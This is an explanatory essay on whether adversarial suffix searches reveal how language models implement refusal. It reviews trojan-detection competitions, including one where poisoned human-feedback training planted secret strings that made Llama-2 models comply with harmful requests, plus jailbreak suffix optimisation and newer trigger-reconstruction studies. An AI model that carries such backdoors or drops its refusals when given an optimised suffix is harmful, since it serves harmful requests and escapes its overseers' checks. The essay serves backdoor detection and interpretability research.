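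A failed search is strong evidence that refusal is distributed only if the search would rarely fail when refusal is localized. Suppose we consider localized and distributed refusal equally likely, and the search fails on 90 percent of models with distributed refusal. If it also fails on 70 percent of models with localized refusal, a failure raises the probability of distributed refusal from 50 percent to only about 56 percent (0.9/(0.9 + 0.7)). If it fails on only 5 percent of models with localized refusal, the probability rises to about 95 percent (0.9/(0.9 + 0.05)). Nobody knows these failure rates for Gemma 3. Tests on models with planted triggers can help estimate how often a search misses a mechanism known to be there.

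How widely a model distributes refusal across its components also doesn't determine how well it resists attack. The invented model with 100 attention heads had distributed refusal but was still easy to attack. Another model might rely on a single neuron and still be hard to attack, because no short string of text can affect that neuron enough. Model size alone is not a good guide either, since Arditi and colleagues disabled refusal by removing one direction in models with up to 72 billion parameters.

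A failed search is more informative if the researchers report how far the loss fell. If the loss barely moved, the optimizer never reached its target state, so the failure is not real evidence against localization at the targeted site. If the refusal signal at that site fell to the level seen on harmless requests and the model still refused, the site was probably not enough to control refusal.

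## Testing the method where the mechanism is known

Nobody knows in advance how an ordinary chat model implements refusal, so researchers have no known mechanism against which to check an explanation based on a suffix. They can instead test the method on a model in which they have planted a backdoor. They run the search as if they knew nothing about the backdoor, then compare the result with what they planted.

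In these tests, the cause of the planted behaviour is the trigger that training tied to it. A search can elicit the behaviour, recover the trigger, or do both. If it only elicits the behaviour, it shows only that a particular input works, and a successful jailbreak suffix by itself shows no more than that.

### One thousand planted triggers

The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2023 competition at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, included a track on planted triggers in language models ("trojan" is another word for backdoor). *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the track's design. The organizers fine-tuned two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, to produce 100 fixed malicious strings, each in response to any of 10 triggers. Contestants received all 100 strings and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the other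 800 triggers.

The elicitation score measured how closely the model's output matched the target string when it received a contestant's guess. The other score, recall, compared the guesses with the planted triggers. For an output with planted triggers $t_1, \dots, t_m$, it was

$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \max_{g \in G} \mathrm{BLEU}(g, t_k)$$

where $G$ is the set of guesses and BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, from 0 to 1. Each planted trigger therefore counts as recovered to the extent that the best guess resembles it.

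| Method | Elicitation | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Three baseline searches | 0.03–0.06 | 0.11–0.13 |
| Standard GCG | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| ARCA, a related search method | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Winning entry, based on GCG | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Randomly sampled sentences | – | 0.14–0.17 |

The winning entry's strings produced almost every target output but resembled the planted triggers about as much as random sentences did. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a baseline of 0.14 for random sentences, only 0.027 below the best entry. The weaker searches scored below this baseline, probably because the planted triggers were ordinary English, which shares fewer word sequences with gibberish than with random sentences.

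The winners on the smaller model describe their work in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024). By their own measurement they elicited every target output, but they report that no team identified the intended triggers. They also started searches at planted triggers to test whether the search would stay there. It stayed at only about 33 percent of them, and at 5.5 percent in an earlier practice model. From the rest, it moved to strings that made the target output more probable. Most planted triggers were therefore not the best solutions to the objective, so a more powerful search would not have solved the problem.

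The organizers had also trained the models to resist standard searches, which made the test harder than finding an ordinary backdoor. But when Straznickas and colleagues started a search from a known trigger for one output, they could often reach a working string for an unrelated output much faster, sometimes within three steps. They suspect that fine-tuning had connected the triggers inside the model. If so, the search revealed a real effect of planting the triggers, even though it did not recover them.

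### Backdoors that switch off refusal

A 2024 competition came closer to the case of refusal. Rando, Croce and colleagues (*Competition Report*, 2024) used human feedback to train five versions of Llama-2-7B to be harmless, but poisoned a quarter of the training data. In the poisoned examples, they added a secret string to the request and made the feedback favour the harmful reply. Each model had its own string, which made it comply with harmful requests in general.

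Contestants looked for a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made each model's replies as harmful as possible. A reward model, a separate network trained to judge safety, scored the replies to 2,300 questions that the contestants had not seen, giving lower scores to more harmful replies.

| Model | No string | Planted string | First-placed entry | Second-placed entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.74 | −12.02 | −6.98 | −5.77 |
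| 2 | 2.50 | −7.14 | −6.97 | −6.48 |
| 3 | 1.86 | −5.88 | −5.65 | −4.94 |
| 4 | 3.18 | −5.18 | −7.09 | −5.18 |
| 5 | 1.77 | −7.52 | −6.73 | −7.33 |

Summed over the five models, the winning entry achieved 91 percent of the planted strings' effect. The second-place entry achieved 84 percent, and it recovered model 4's planted string exactly and model 5's except for the last character. In a trial on other questions, random strings had about 17 percent of the planted strings' effect, so random strings are a fairer baseline than no string.

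Model 4 shows that a string can elicit harmful replies without revealing the planted backdoor trigger. The second-placed team submitted the trigger itself, but the first-placed team won with a string that shares no tokens with it, because the contest scored only harm and that string got more harmful replies. An analyst who had only the winning string would know that the model could be made to comply, but would have no clue to the trigger.

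The winning string might activate the planted backdoor in another way, or it might be an ordinary jailbreak. Testing it on the other four models, which have different backdoors, would help distinguish these possibilities. If it also stopped them from refusing, it would not depend on model 4's backdoor. Failure would be harder to interpret, because ordinary suffixes often fail to transfer too.

Recovery went better than in 2023 largely because the top two teams used information beyond the models' outputs. All five models came from the same base model, so the teams could compare them and look for tokens whose vectors had changed unusually. For four of the models, this narrowed the first-placed team's candidates from about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62. The organizers had also revealed that the strings contained no spaces and that some were readable English, which the second-placed team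 used to guess missing words.

Contestants in 2023 could also compare their model with the original, so access to another model cannot fully explain the 2024 results. But the 2023 model contained 1,000 triggers made of ordinary sentences, while each 2024 model had one short trigger string that appeared in a quarter of the training data and probably left a much clearer trace. Graham and colleagues later ran EPO on the 2024 models without comparing them, and it failed to recover the multi-token triggers. The near-exact recoveries are therefore better evidence for comparing models than for optimizing inputs. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor will rarely have several closely related models to compare.

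### Asking people to identify the trigger

Even when a search recovers part of a trigger, a person has to recognize it. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this with image classifiers in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. Feature synthesis tools, which include feature visualization and adversarial patches, build inputs from scratch to produce a chosen response.

The researchers planted 12 trojans in one classifier. Four responded to a small picture pasted into the image, four to a visual style applied to the whole image, and four to an everyday object in the scene. For example, the classifier learned to label photos containing a certain household object as "cicada". The pasted pictures and styles worked on 82 to 100 percent of test images, but the everyday objects on only 31 to 43 percent.

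For each of nine tools, 100 people looked at synthesized images and chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5 percent of the time. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine tools together. The best tools did clearly better than chance, but none helped people choose correctly more than half the time. The combined images gave the best result, though their lead was not statistically significant. No tool worked for the visual styles.

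The strongest tools included the image-generator method that Casper, Nadeau and colleagues introduced in 2021 and two new variants of it. One form of feature visualization also did well when it targeted the output class, but visualizing the internal neurons most strongly associated with that class was less helpful. Casper, Li and colleagues suggest that several neurons usually recognize a trigger together, so visualizing them one by one produces irrelevant features.

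The multiple-choice format made the task easier than interpreting an unfamiliar suffix. Casper, Li and colleagues also warn that planted triggers tend to have an unusually strong link to the response, so real faults may be harder to find. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, which introduces a follow-up contest, describes this kind of benchmark as a basic sanity check.

### Newer attempts to reconstruct triggers

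Several studies from 2026 recover planted triggers much more reliably. Most of them use information that a search for a target output ignores.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that models often memorize the examples used to plant a backdoor. Their scanner gets a model to reproduce such examples and searches them for the trigger. It found working triggers in 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The average similarity between the reconstructed and true triggers ranged from 0.65 to 1 (identical) across model families.

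They also tested six models that write insecure code when triggered. The scanner recovered all or much of the trigger in four and missed the backdoor in one. In the sixth, it found a string that more than doubled the rate of insecure code but did not resemble the true trigger. Part of a trigger was often enough to activate a backdoor. In the smallest model with a fixed output, a single token from the trigger set off the behaviour about half the time. So a model trained to respond to one trigger can also respond to many other strings.

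Memorization helps less when the trigger is a kind of content instead of a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor of this type. Only one of 512 texts sampled from the model was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* used a model's activations to reconstruct triggers defined by their meaning. This worked for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

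In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for optimization itself. They planted triggers in language models that classify text. An ordinary search for a trigger that made reviews look positive mostly found words of praise, which push any such model toward a positive label. One word of the real trigger ranked 830th among single tokens. When they penalized candidates that moved the model's internal state in the same direction as ordinary positive reviews, that word rose to second.

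With this penalty, the search on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model recovered 25 of 30 trigger tokens under one poisoning method and all 30 under another. Without it, the search recovered 5 and 8, respectively. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) reports similar gains in models with up to 12 billion parameters that generate free text. For a three-token trigger, the search with the penalty scored 24 to 30 out of 30, compared with 7 to 19 for the other method tested.

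The penalty works because the planted trigger differs from the natural features of its target class. When Li and colleagues used two words of praise as the trigger, their method detected none of the ten backdoored models. This limits the method's usefulness for studying refusal, because ordinary refusal depends on features the model uses for harmful requests in general. A penalty on natural features could steer the search away from the mechanism an analyst wants to find.

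### From the trigger to the mechanism

Finding the trigger also does not show which parts of the network respond to it. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) ranked possible trigger tokens by comparing only the weights of backdoored models and their base models. The top-ranked token was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models. But the backdoor barely depended on the weights used for this ranking, since it still worked 97 percent of the time after Khilar restored them to their original values.

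*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models in which a planted trigger switches the language of the reply. Sparse-autoencoder features could distinguish prompts with the trigger almost perfectly, but some of these features did not control the switch. Removing certain features from the residual stream did suppress the switch. A feature that reliably detects the trigger is therefore only a candidate for the mechanism until an intervention confirms its role.

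Planted mechanisms would be better stand-ins for ordinary ones if they used the same parts of the network. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared the ten attention heads most important for a language-switching trigger with the ten most important for the output language in ordinary use. Across three model sizes, the two lists shared between three and six heads (0.18 to 0.43 of all heads on either list). The planted behaviour therefore relied partly on existing components.

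*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports a result that seems to conflict with this. In an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, the trigger's signal passed through the intermediate layers along directions perpendicular to those that normally represent language. Both findings can be true, because the same heads can process signals that travel along different directions. The planted mechanism would then resemble the natural one in its components but not in its directions.

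### How closely a planted trigger resembles refusal

Planted triggers that bypass refusal share some features with ordinary jailbreaks. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that adding the trigger made a model's internal representation of a harmful request more like that of a harmless one. Many jailbreaks have a similar effect. Words other than the planted trigger could also elicit harmful replies, just as more than one input can bypass ordinary refusal.

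The main difference is that Rando and colleagues didn't know where refusal was implemented. They planted an exception to it, but the models learned refusal itself through fairly ordinary safety training, so its location was as uncertain as in any other chat model. Their competition can show whether a search finds a known string, but not whether an analyst can correctly infer where refusal is implemented.

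A backdoor with a fixed output is even less like a jailbreak suffix, because the model can ignore the request when the trigger is present. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the other tokens in the prompt barely attended to the trigger. A jailbreak suffix, by contrast, has to stop refusal while preserving enough information about the request for the model to answer it.

These differences make it hard to apply either successes or failures on planted triggers to refusal. A strong planted link may be easier to find than a mechanism learned from varied examples of harm, but a long password can be harder to find because far fewer inputs match it.

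A closer test would control how models implement refusal. Researchers could train some models to rely on a small, known set of components for refusal and others to spread it over many, while keeping their refusal rates similar. *No Single Neuron of Failure* and *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* describe training methods that could help produce the second kind. The researchers would have to confirm the difference by ablation, since training a model to distribute refusal might not work.

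Analysts could then receive suffixes and activation measurements from each model and classify the model without being told which kind it is. With 20 models, random guessing would classify 15 or more correctly only about 2 percent of the time. The score should depend only on these classifications, because suffixes might stop refusal equally well in both kinds of model.
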